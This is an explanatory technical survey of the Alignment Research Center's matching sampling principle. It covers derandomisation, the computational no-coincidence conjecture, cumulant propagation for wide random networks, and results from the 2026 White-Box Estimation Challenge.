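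ARC's example is small enough to check all 512 ways of choosing the signs of its nine literals. Depending on the choice, between 20 and 23 assignments satisfy the formula, and the average is 21.4375, which is exactly 32 × (7/8)³. The version above is one of 96 with the minimum of 20.

The calculation takes almost no time, but it doesn't solve any individual formula. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates this with a family of functions on N inputs. Half the functions always output 0, half output 1 on exactly one input, and no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds apart. ARC expects that a suitable family of 3-CNF formulas, the kind used in 3-SAT, behaves this way. Each function's average output p is either 0 or 1/N. The sensible estimate is 1/(2N), which is the average of p over the family but not the value of p for any function in it.

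More information about a formula can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, 200 clauses and no negations. The independence estimate is (7/8)²⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². But an assignment with many true variables makes every clause more likely to be true. If 67 of the variables are true, each clause is true with probability about 97%. ARC suggests treating the clauses as independent only after fixing the number of true variables, and then averaging over that number. This gives about 2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 800,000 times the original estimate. The new estimate is also the exact average over negation-free formulas of this size, if each clause has three different variables chosen at random.

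Correcting for even one lopsided variable can change the independence estimate substantially. If x₁ appears in 20 clauses and is never negated, setting it to true satisfies all 20, while setting it to false leaves 20 shorter clauses that are harder to satisfy. Averaging the two cases raises the estimate by a factor of about 7. ARC proposes using linear regression to combine such corrections for all the variables. On random formulas, this has a lower mean squared error than grouping assignments by the number of true variables, but it can return "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

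These estimates are good when the formula is typical of the class they average over. They can be very poor if somebody chose the formula for a special property, for example by building it around a hidden solution. The Alignment Research Center warns that, for the same reason, treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate. In the MSP, the explanation π has to describe what makes the trained network unusual.

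### Could a deterministic estimator match sampling?

The real difficulty may be doing without random samples. Complexity theorists have studied this problem for decades under the name derandomisation. Their central estimation task is the circuit acceptance probability problem, in which a deterministic algorithm receives a Boolean circuit and must estimate the fraction of inputs on which the circuit outputs 1, to within a fixed additive error such as 0.1.

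A polynomial-time solution (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size) would imply P = BPP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that deterministic algorithms can solve in polynomial time. BPP is the class that algorithms that use coin flips can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. A BPP algorithm's coin flips can serve as the inputs to a circuit that outputs 1 on at least two thirds of its inputs if the answer is "yes" and on at most one third if it is "no". Estimating this fraction to within 0.1 is therefore enough to determine the answer.

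Most complexity theorists expect that P = BPP. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved that the two are equal if some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size. Their proof uses a pseudorandom generator with seeds so short that an algorithm can try them all.

The MSP has a tight time limit, so the extra time needed to remove randomness matters too. In *Simple and Fast Derandomization from Very Hard Functions* (2021), Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed that, under strong hardness assumptions, a deterministic algorithm needs only about n times as long as a randomised one on inputs of length n. Under a further conjecture, this factor cannot be reduced substantially in the worst case. If the deterministic algorithm only has to succeed on average, the factor falls to an arbitrarily small power of n. In the estimation problem, the input describes the network,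 so n is roughly |θ|, the length of the network's parameters in bits.

### One list of inputs for every network

A simpler argument leads to the same factor without any unproved assumption. Choose N inputs at random, once, and use the same list for every network with a given architecture. For any single θ, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the list is misleading by more than ε at 2exp(−2Nε²). There are 2^|θ| possible settings of θ. By the union bound, the chance that at least one event occurs is at most the sum of their individual chances, so the list misleads for some θ with probability at most

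2^|θ| × 2exp(−2Nε²).

This falls below 1 once N exceeds about 0.35|θ|/ε², so at least one list of that length must be good for every θ at once. For 1,000-bit parameters and ε = 0.01, that length is about 3.5 million inputs, compared with the 38,000 random inputs that sufficed for a single network.

An estimator with this list built in is deterministic. It runs the network on the listed inputs and returns the average output. Its error is at most ε for every θ, and it uses no explanation. If the outputs are 0 or 1, the estimator can also satisfy the stricter limit based on the variance, up to a constant factor, by rounding averages very close to 0 or 1 to those values. It breaks only the time limit, by a factor of about |θ|.

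Even that factor disappears if the error only has to be small on average over contexts, as in ARC's repaired principle. The estimator can store a separate list of about 1/ε² inputs for each context. Some of these lists may give poor estimates for a particular network. But if there are far more contexts than bits in θ, it is so unlikely that many lists do so for the same network that the union bound again covers every θ, with an average squared error of about ε². The estimator would be enormous, but the principle limits its running time, not its size.

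None of this is mechanistic under the working rule in Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center. A fixed list of cases uses no randomness at run time, but the estimate still relies on those cases being representative. The same is true of a sampler that runs through every seed of a pseudorandom generator.

A theorem guarantees that a good list of inputs exists, so the estimator arguably assumes nothing here. This is another case that an informal definition of "mechanistic" does not clearly settle. But the theorem is about all networks, so it does not explain why a particular network has the average it does. It applies in exactly the same way to a network that always outputs 1 and to an unstructured network whose outputs happen to average 0.7. A list of inputs therefore offers no prospect of the large gains on structured networks that ARC hopes for.

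### Must the estimator be able to check the explanation?

The Alignment Research Center would have to allow the estimator G more time, by the same factor |θ|, if explanations had to be verifiable, meaning that G could confirm that π describes the network correctly.

The difficulty comes from networks that someone has selected because their random outputs have an unusual average. One example is the 1,000-bit θ whose random table of outputs, covering say 2³⁰ inputs, has an average about 37 standard deviations from 1/2.

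If G relies only on what it can check, it uses 1/2 for every entry it has not seen. This is still more accurate than sampling with very few runs, but sampling is more accurate from about 775,000 runs onwards. At 1.5 million runs, G would have to check about 30% of the table to match sampling's accuracy, which takes around 200 times as many runs. This factor grows in proportion to |θ|.

The fixed list and the verifiable explanation both require this much because an adversary can choose from 2^|θ| networks. The list has to work for all of them, and G has to handle the worst case among them.

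ARC gives two reasons for letting G accept an unproven claim that θ is unlucky. Both apply to the train-and-explain version, in which an explaining algorithm tracks training and outputs π. First, a solution to that version already guarantees accuracy on average over the randomness of training, so G doesn't need to check the claim separately. Second, training might itself try many random values of θ and keep an unlucky one. The explaining algorithm would have access to this search but would have no short proof to give G. Accepting the claim seems reasonable as long as the guarantee holds. Without it, a faulty explaining algorithm could give G a false claim, and G might have no way to detect the error.

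### When the network is an arbitrary program

An architecture that treats θ as a program is a time-limited version of a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Solving the MSP for this architecture would solve every other case, so it is a natural place to look for an approach that could prove the whole principle, or for an obstacle.

The Alignment Research Center outlines an approach based on compression. It calls a program efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can reconstruct it in time proportional to its length and then run it. The center hopes that any structure that would make a naive estimate inaccurate also makes the program compressible.

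The plan has two steps:

1. Find an estimator that needs no explanation and works on every program that is not efficiently compressible.
2. For any other program, let π be its compressed form. G checks that π really reconstructs the program and then applies the estimator from step 1 to π.

For example, θ might look random but come from a pseudorandom generator with a short seed. Nobody could efficiently recognise this from θ alone. If π contained the seed, G could rerun the generator and compare its output with θ. G could therefore verify this explanation, unlike the assertion that θ is unlucky.

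The unlucky tables seem to be a problem for step 1. For example, a program might apply a hash function with a 1,000-bit key, chosen from all possible keys because it gives the most extreme average output. The key can be described briefly as the one with the most extreme average, but finding it from that description would require an astronomically long search. The program is therefore probably not efficiently compressible, yet its average is far from what an estimator without advice would give. ARC presents the approach only as a possibility and says it is unclear whether an algorithm that monitors training would have enough time to find the compressed form.

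### Does every surprising network have an explanation?

Sometimes the missing explanation is short. The Alignment Research Center describes a network that computes a complicated function h(x) in its first layer, computes h(x) again in its second, and outputs 1 if the two results agree. It always outputs 1, and the explanation is just that both layers compute the same function. A method that models each layer separately may treat the two results as independent coin flips and return 0.5, whereas a sampler gets the right answer from a single run.

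The MSP requires a suitable explanation for every network, including those whose structure nobody has found. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its belief that such explanations exist on Gowers's no-coincidence principle. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns that principle into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits, which are logical circuits whose gates lose no information, so different inputs always lead to different outputs.

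Let R be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence, written P(R), is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs. If R behaves like a random permutation, each has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros, so we expect 2ⁿ such cases. The probability of finding none is about e^(−2ⁿ). With n = 10, the expected number is 1,024 and the probability of none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

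Some circuits do have the property. A circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, for example. In that case the reason is obvious, and the conjecture is that there is always something to point to. Formally, it says that a polynomial-time checking algorithm V exists such that:

- for every R with the property P, some explanation π of polynomial length makes V accept R;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

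The Alignment Research Center arrived at this version after simpler ones failed. It first considered circuits that output 1 on every input. Many natural kinds of random circuit almost always give a constant output, so a constant output isn't much of a coincidence. V could also do well by running the circuit on a few random or pseudorandom inputs and accepting if it always got 1. ARC therefore looked for a property whose violations a sampler would miss. In a typical reversible circuit, a random input ending in n zeros violates P with a chance of only about 2⁻ⁿ, so checking a few inputs is useless when n is large.

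### Why 99% and not all?

If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a short, checkable proof. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP, because then every formula with no satisfying assignment would have a short proof that none exists.

The link to coNP comes from a simple construction. Take an ordinary circuit with n inputs and one output. Build a reversible circuit that receives three n-bit strings, x, y and z. It leaves them all alone if the ordinary circuit outputs 1 on x, and flips every bit of z if it outputs 0. An input with z equal to all zeros gives an output ending in n zeros only if the ordinary circuit outputs 1. The property P therefore holds exactly when the ordinary circuit never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote has this the wrong way round, apparently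 by a slip.)

The 99% condition allows V to accept some circuits that only might have the property. Suppose R leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only the scrambled bits matter, and there are 2ⁿ ways to set them so that they end in n zeros. Each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so the expected number of such cases is one, and the probability that there are none is 1/e, or about 37%. V must accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, and it can do so by checking only that the first n bits are unchanged. It will then also accept the 63% that lack the property, which is allowed because circuits of this kind are very rare among random ones.

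*Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, an outside reply, argues that the gap between 99% and 100% may be smaller than it looks. It gives a way to reduce V's mistakes, which are the circuits that V accepts even though they lack property P. The set of mistakes is in NP, because an explanation that V accepts and an input that violates P together prove that a circuit is a mistake. A standard conversion can therefore turn any circuit R into another circuit, f(R), that lacks P exactly when R is a mistake. The new test accepts R only if V accepts both R and f(R), each with a suitable explanation.

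Circuits with the property always pass, because f(R) then has the property too. When a circuit passes by mistake, f(R) lacks the property, so V may reject it. The reply assumes the conversion can be chosen so that V rejects at least a fixed fraction δ of these circuits. Repeating the procedure m times then reduces the mistakes from 1% of the circuits that lack the property to at most 1% × (1 − δ)^m of them. With δ = 0.1, each tenfold reduction takes about 22 rounds.

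This does not prove NP = coNP, because the explanations and the running time can grow extremely fast with the number of rounds. The assumption about δ is also unproved. V's mistakes share some structure with circuits that have the property, and the conversion might preserve that structure. The reply's author finds the assumption plausible and is inclined to think ARC's conjecture is false.

Disproving the conjecture would be hard because it would also settle a famous open problem. If NP = coNP, then a V with no mistakes exists and the conjecture holds, so a disproof would show that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. Proving the conjecture may be impossible. The Alignment Research Center suspects that, if true, it is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could completely rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. The center still thinks researchers could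 find a particular V that probably works.

Even a proof of the conjecture would not establish the MSP, because the conjecture concerns only one property of one kind of circuit. It also allows explanations whose length is polynomial in the circuit's size, whereas the MSP allows only a constant times the length of θ. ARC believes, however, that explanations only slightly longer than the circuit would be enough for the conjecture. V's explanations also need not describe structure in any natural sense. ARC still takes the conjecture seriously as a test of its general outlook. It says that a disproof might cause it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable and to change its research direction, unless the conjecture failed because of a flaw in how ARC had stated it.

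### A version for neural networks

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for random networks that could replace the circuits. Calling a property an outrageous coincidence requires a baseline in which the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, and many random networks don't provide one.

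In a very wide network with random weights, the values that two inputs produce at a given neuron before the activation function σ have some correlation k. Dunbar and Aaronson scale the weights so that the size of these values stays constant from layer to layer. The correlation in the next layer then depends only on k and σ. If k is 0, the next correlation is the square of the average of σ(z), divided by the average of σ(z)², where z is a standard normal variable.

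For ReLU this ratio is 1/π. Two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one such step and 0.49 after two, and it keeps rising towards 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output for very different inputs. If the average of σ(z) is zero, as it is for tanh, a correlation of 0 stays at 0 and other correlations shrink towards 0. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from ReLU has the same effect, and small correlations then fall by about 27% per layer.

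Dunbar and Aaronson show that a network with a non-linear activation function has nearly independent outputs exactly when the function's average is zero. Their argument relies on an approximation for wide networks and excludes pairs of inputs that are multiples of each other. The result is also weaker than the one for reversible circuits, because at practical sizes the remaining dependence between a network's outputs shrinks only as a power of its width, whereas for reversible circuits it is exponentially small. The difference matters for a conjecture about astronomically unlikely events, since even a small dependence could make them much more likely.

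Their version of the conjecture uses tanh networks that take an input of n values, each −1 or 1, and produce n outputs. The coincidence is that no input makes all the outputs negative. As stated, however, this isn't rare. Each input makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, so the expected number of such inputs is exactly one. If different inputs behave almost independently, about 37% of random networks have this property by chance. V would then have to accept all of these while rejecting 99% of random networks, which is impossible.

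A small change can probably save the idea. If the property were that no input makes the first half of the outputs negative, the expected number of such inputs would be 2^(n/2), and finding none would again be extraordinary. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the neural-network conjecture is true. They think that if ARC's original conjecture is true, that is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and if it is false, that is evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, in which case we should expect to find them inside AI models. Training selects networks very differently from drawing random weights, so either result would be indirect evidence about the models people use.

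## Have estimators matched sampling on random networks and formulas?

Networks with random weights are the easiest place to test the matching sampling principle (MSP). They need no explanation π, because nothing in a network of independent random weights is special enough to point out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats the weights as the context c, so an estimator only has to be accurate on average over random weights. ARC starts with random networks because training does too, and it hopes to build an estimator for the random network and then adapt it to each step of training.

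### From one neuron to one layer

Calculation can beat sampling even for a single neuron. Let Z be a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1). Integration gives the exact average of ReLU(Z), 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The variance of ReLU(Z) is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341, so sampling needs about 0.341/0.01² ≈ 3,400 draws for a root-mean-square error of 0.01.

The same integral gives the average output of every neuron in the first hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with standard normal inputs. Each neuron applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs, called its pre-activation. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so if the squares of the weights add up to s², the neuron's average output is 0.399s. The outputs of a network with one hidden layer are weighted sums of these neurons' outputs, so their averages can be computed exactly too.

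The second hidden layer is harder because its inputs have passed through ReLU, so they are never negative and can't be normally distributed. They also depend on each other, because they all come from the same x. An exact calculation would have to track a distribution in n dimensions, where n is the width of the network, and this distribution becomes more complicated with every layer. Cumulant propagation tracks a short summary of the distribution instead.

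### What cumulants record

The first-order cumulants of a set of variables are their means, and the second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. A covariance measures how two variables move together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and three-way dependence, and there are cumulants of every higher order. For a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal.

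Cumulants come from ordinary averages of products. For two variables,

E[XᵢXⱼ] = κ(Xᵢ)κ(Xⱼ) + κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ),

where κ stands for a cumulant. For longer products, one adds up all the ways of splitting the variables into groups, and each way contributes the product of its groups' cumulants.

In a wide random network, a few low-order cumulants describe the distribution of the pre-activations well. Each pre-activation is a randomly weighted sum of many outputs, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a normal distribution as the width n grows, and its higher cumulants shrink.

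The method sets a maximum order K and begins with the inputs, whose variances are all 1 and whose other cumulants are all 0. It then updates the cumulants at each operation in the network. Finally, it returns the first-order cumulants of the output, which are the estimated averages.

### The two updates

The update is exact at a matrix multiplication. If W is the weight matrix, μ the list of means and Σ the table of covariances, the new means are Wμ and the new covariances are WΣWᵀ. At width n, the third-order cumulants form an n × n × n table, and the update multiplies it by W along each dimension. Updating the cumulants of order k takes about n^(k+1) operations. At width 256, the third-order table has almost 17 million entries and the fourth-order table has more than 4 billion.

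The update at an activation function is approximate. It uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other under a normal distribution. The first few are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. For ReLU and a standard normal pre-activation, the expansion begins

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

The first term is the average output. The others determine how the outputs of different neurons vary together. If two standard normal pre-activations have correlation ρ, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is

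ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + smaller terms.

Third-order cumulants correct the estimated averages for skew in the pre-activations. Suppose a pre-activation has mean 1, variance 1 and third cumulant 0.3. If it were normal, the average ReLU output would be 1.083. The correction is the third Hermite coefficient, −0.242, times 0.3/6, which lowers the estimate by about 0.012.

A general formula gives the joint cumulants of several neurons' outputs at every order. We choose one Hermite term for each neuron and give the neuron as many "legs" as the term's degree. We then group the legs in every way that links all the neurons together. Up to factorials, each grouping contributes the product of the chosen Hermite coefficients and the cumulants of its groups. A group can't be a single leg or a pair of legs from the same neuron, because the Hermite coefficients already account for each neuron's mean and variance.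 The sum over all choices of Hermite terms and groupings can be very long or infinite, so the algorithm keeps only the contributions that matter at the chosen order.

### Why repeated indices need special care

Truncating the sum works for two different neurons but fails when the same neuron appears twice. At width 256, two different pre-activations typically have a correlation of around 1/√256, or 1/16. The first term of the covariance formula is then 0.0156 and the second is 0.0003, so omitting the second changes the covariance by only about 2%.

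A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so ρ = 1. The first term is then 0.25, but the true variance is 0.341. The estimate is 27% too low, and a wider network doesn't reduce this error. The error also carries over to the next layer, where the average of each ReLU output depends on the variance of its pre-activation.

The algorithm fixes this by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. For K = 2, this means calculating the average of ReLU(Z)² exactly, which is 1/2, and subtracting 0.399² to get 0.341. When K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one number that summarizes the most important cumulants of the next order. For K = 1, this number is the sum of the variances, so the method carries n means and one total variance from layer to layer. That version takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

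In May 2026, Wilson Wu and five colleagues published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which tests a version without these two adjustments. That version's error stopped falling as the networks grew wider, and it was no longer competitive with sampling. Other researchers had already propagated means and covariances through networks. The paper extends the method to any order and shows how the error depends on width.

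### The theorems

Wilson Wu and colleagues consider networks with a fixed number of hidden layers and independent, normally distributed weights with variance 2/n. The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over standard normal inputs. The last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the average over all such networks is zero, and the estimator has to use the particular network's weights to do better than guessing zero.

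One run of the network takes about n² operations per layer, so Monte Carlo sampling reaches a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²). By the first theorem, cumulant propagation achieves the same error within the same time bound for polynomial activation functions as n grows. The second theorem lowers the time by a factor of n, to O(n/ε²), if ε² is at most about 1/n².

Both theorems follow from the mean squared error of order-K propagation, which is O(1/n^K). The estimator uses the smallest K for which n^K is at least 1/ε², so n^K is also less than n/ε². The basic algorithm takes about n^(K+1) steps, which is then less than n²/ε². From the third order upwards, the largest table can be compressed from n^K numbers to n^(K−1), and working with this "factorized" form reduces the number of steps by a factor of n.

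For example, take n = 1,000 and ε² = 10⁻⁶. Sampling needs a million runs at about a million operations each, or 10¹² operations per layer. K = 2 is enough for cumulant propagation, which takes about 10⁹. (Both figures leave out constant factors.)

These theorems settle only part of the MSP for random networks. The tolerance ε may shrink as the width n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. It remains unknown whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling when ε goes to zero at a fixed width, or when the number of layers grows without limit. The theorems also don't cover ReLU, because it is not a polynomial, although Wilson Wu and colleagues believe that the proofs would cover it with more work.

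### What happened at realistic widths

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, with K from 1 to 4. To get the true averages, the team ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs, far more than any of the estimators could use. They measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions or multiplications.

At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorized methods had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling using the same compute. With 4 hidden layers, the advantage was mostly between 10 and 100 times. With 8 hidden layers, the fourth-order method did worse than sampling. The methods did badly on narrow networks, and raising K could make them worse.

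The team also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws. This improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than cumulant propagation did on the shallow networks. Results for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, were similar to those for ReLU. For GELU and tanh, the algorithm computes one-dimensional averages from 100 fixed points. The team concedes that this step is arguably not mechanistic, a borderline question that also arises with two-dimensional integrals.

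The methods show large gains over sampling in counted operations, but they generally compare less well in running time. On B200 graphics processors, they still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers. The count leaves out redundant work that a better program would avoid, and the existing program spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which it performs inefficiently. Wilson Wu and colleagues expect better code to close most of the gap between the two measures.

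Depth is a more basic problem. The error of sampling, measured against the variance of a single run, does not grow with the number of layers L. For cumulant propagation, the paper conjectures an error of at most a constant times (L/n)^K, and its measurements roughly agree. Doubling the number of layers would then multiply the third-order error by eight. The team believes that a sample-free method without this weakness is possible, but does not have one. (The paper also applies its method to rare events, where the advantage over sampling grows, and to training a small network, where it did slightly worse than ordinary gradient descent.)

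### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

ARC developed a related technique on simpler random problems. The first, from 2025, begins with k random directions v₁ to v_k in n-dimensional space. The task is to estimate the probability that another random direction x has a non-negative dot product with all of them. Each vᵢ restricts x to one half of the space, so this probability is the fraction of the space that meets all k conditions. It is also the probability that every neuron in a random one-layer ReLU network is active.

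If the directions are all at right angles, the answer is 2⁻ᵏ. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, but the small departures add up. The Alignment Research Center handles them by building a polynomial that approximates the allowed region:

1. Start with the constant function 1.
2. Multiply it by a function that is 1 where x satisfies the next condition and 0 elsewhere.
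3. Replace the product with the closest polynomial of degree d or less.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining conditions, then compute the average of the final polynomial exactly.

The degree d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, matching 10,000 samples therefore takes polynomials of degree 2. Staying within the time limit was difficult, and ARC did it by writing the polynomials in Hermite form. ARC reports that the resulting method is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice.

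The method depends on the directions having no preferred orientation. ARC has no general solution for directions drawn from an arbitrarily stretched normal distribution or for directions produced by a learning algorithm.

Random k-CNF formulas generalise 3-SAT to clauses of k literals. The fraction of assignments that satisfy such a formula is the average of a product with one factor for each clause, just as the half-space probability is the average of a product with one factor for each direction. ARC's method again multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies after each step. Because the distribution of the remaining factors is known, the method can keep the parts of the running product that are most likely to affect the final answer. For random 3-SAT, it roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. This doesn't conflict with the hardness of 3-SAT, because the error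 is averaged over random formulas.

ARC also reported success on the permanents of random n × n matrices whose entries are +1 or −1. There are n! ways to choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column. The permanent is the sum, over all these choices, of the product of the chosen entries. Dividing it by n! gives an average, which random sampling can estimate.

Matching the sampler is trivial here. In a random ±1 matrix, the products from different choices are uncorrelated and average zero, so an estimator that always returns 0 has a mean squared error of exactly 1/n!. For a 10 × 10 matrix, this is as accurate as taking 3.6 million samples. With entries of 0 and 1, the products are correlated and zero is a poor guess. ARC has since turned to permanents with correlated products, and its method for them is still further behind sampling.

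### A public contest on deeper networks

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better estimators for random ReLU networks. ARC said that its own methods break down as networks get deeper and that it was very confident they could be improved. It also wanted to learn how much language models could contribute, and encouraged entrants to use them.

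The contest is open to all methods, and AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* lists Monte Carlo sampling, white-box analysis and hybrids among the options. But ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

The warm-up round used networks with 8 hidden layers of width 256, and Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers. Each entry had 60 seconds and 2.72 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per network, enough FLOPs to run the network about 65,000 times. The score (lower was better) was the squared error on the final layer multiplied by the fraction of the budget used, with any fraction below 10% counted as 10%.

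The official Phase 1 ranking is not yet final. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the entries were being rerun on private networks and that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers therefore made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation.

The conjectured error law shows how much the change might help, because the error depends on the ratio of layers to width:

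| Networks | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Outcome for cumulant propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 paper | 256 | 2 | 1/128 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| May 2026 paper | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | Mostly 10 to 100 times better |
| May 2026 paper | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Worse than sampling at fourth order |
| Contest, Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Variations of sampling tended to lead |
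| Contest, Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Open until 17 October 2026 |

### How the samplers got ahead

Entrants' own reports give more detail, but the entrants measured their own programs and often used language models to write the code and the reports. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes one entrant's work with Claude. The entry began as covariance propagation, the K = 2 method, which had a mean squared error of 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ on 100 public networks, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for plain sampling with 5,000 inputs.

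Two standard tricks together then reduced the sampler's error to 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ with the same number of inputs. The first pairs every input x with −x, so that the inputs average exactly zero. The second, whitening, adjusts the inputs so that their variances and covariances are also exactly right.

This comparison overstates the failure of covariance propagation, because the scoring rule gives no credit for using less than 10% of the budget. The method was about as accurate as 700 random samples, according to the entrant's figures, and takes about as many operations as 900 samples, according to the formula in the May 2026 paper. So for the same number of operations, it nearly matched plain sampling even at a depth of 32.

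Extra computing does little to improve cumulant propagation. A sampler can halve its squared error by doubling its runs, but cumulant propagation has to move up to the next order to become more accurate. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, cites an entrant who measured a 46-fold gain from ARC's third-order method with 4 layers but only a 1.3-fold gain with 32. The fourth-order method ran out of memory.

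The same census reports that multiplying the covariance method's estimates by 0.992 cuts its squared error to about a third, which would make it more accurate than plain sampling for the same compute. Nobody has derived this number from the structure of the networks. The entrant fitted it to known answers for other networks, and applying it to new ones is the kind of inductive step that ARC's working rule forbids.

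Some of the strongest published entries used a fixed list of 66,048 inputs for every network. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output. The average length of an input is known exactly, so only the average over directions has to be estimated. The list consists of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions, plus the opposite of each direction, all spread very evenly. One such entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), scored 4.2 times better than the contest's Monte Carlo reference on the public networks. Part of that gain came from a faster way to multiply matrices.

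These lists are a practical version of the fixed list from derandomisation arguments, and they are equally hard to classify. The full list gives the exact average over all directions for polynomials up to degree 5, which is a structural reason to trust it. But the estimate still relies on unseen directions resembling the listed ones for any of the network's behaviour that these polynomials don't capture.

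A better list would hardly reduce the error. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports a proof by another entrant, kaileh57, about lists of at most this size whose inputs have fixed, non-negative weights. In a model of very wide random networks, no such list can reduce the expected error by more than about 0.02% compared with the existing one, which already has about a third less error than random pairs of opposite inputs. To gain much more accuracy from the same number of runs, an estimator has to use the particular network's weights.

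### Better analytic methods and hybrids

One entry, by Team Puffi, made progress on mechanistic estimation. It keeps third-order cumulants but replaces the very large fourth-order table with a small fitted summary. jamesrahenry reports that this cut the third-order method's error by 77% and beat the full fourth-order method with roughly 1/200 of the compute. Its error was still 7.94 times that of evenly spread sampling on the same networks.

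Analytic estimates have been more useful as aids to sampling. Team Puffi's best entry estimates the average activations at layer 9 analytically, compares them with the averages from the sampled inputs, and uses the difference to correct its final estimate. This correction reduced the error by about 18%.

trim_qewas (2026), in *The Compendium*, blends an analytic estimate with a sampling estimate. The analytic estimate had a squared error of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, the sampling estimate 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, and the blend 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. If the errors of the two estimates are independent, the best blend gives the analytic estimate a weight of only about 8%.

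The same entrant found that replacing the analytic branch's estimated means and covariances with the true ones at every layer would have improved the blended score to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, better than the 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ that Team Puffi's sampler achieved. Normal approximations could therefore improve a lot at this depth if somebody can find a way to keep the means and covariances accurate from layer to layer with little compute.

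The public scores may change. Two top entries had scores far better than any published method could explain, and both disappeared from the leaderboard after a final rescoring. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the entrant marius_binner pointed to a submission that used the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones, which suggested that it might be fitting the public cases. Private re-evaluation should expose entries like that. It is less likely to improve the standing of the analytic methods, because their errors on the public networks were much larger.

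### Is plain sampling a demanding enough standard?

Monte Carlo sampling is a convenient standard because its error formula is exact and applies to every network. But the contest shows that a sampler can beat it by a factor of four with better inputs and faster arithmetic, without any understanding of the particular network. The MSP's time limit ignores constant factors of this size, so an estimator could satisfy the principle and still be a poor choice in practice.

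ARC aims to match more than plain sampling. Wilson Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match any estimation procedure, provided it also has access to the process that selected the network. If they are right, one could, for example, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. The contest entries are evidence that nobody has yet found such an estimator for untrained random networks with 32 layers of width 256, which have no hidden structure to explain, but the entries can't show that none exists.

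Phase 2 is a fairer test of the existing theory because its networks have the same ratio of layers to width as the 4-layer networks on which cumulant propagation did so well. It is still difficult to pass because the compute budget is tight. By the leading terms of the published formulas for operation counts, the third-order method would need about four times the operations that Phase 2 allows, while the second-order method would need about 5% of the allowance. An early entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combines covariance propagation, weighted at 75%, with improved sampling and reports an error about 25% below its baseline on the public networks.

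## What does it mean to know as much about a model as gradient descent does?

An estimator can treat a random network's weights as random because they were drawn at random. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights until the network does something that almost no random network does, so an estimate that still treats them as random will be badly wrong. To meet the gradient-descent standard, an estimator has to correct for the effect of training on the weights.

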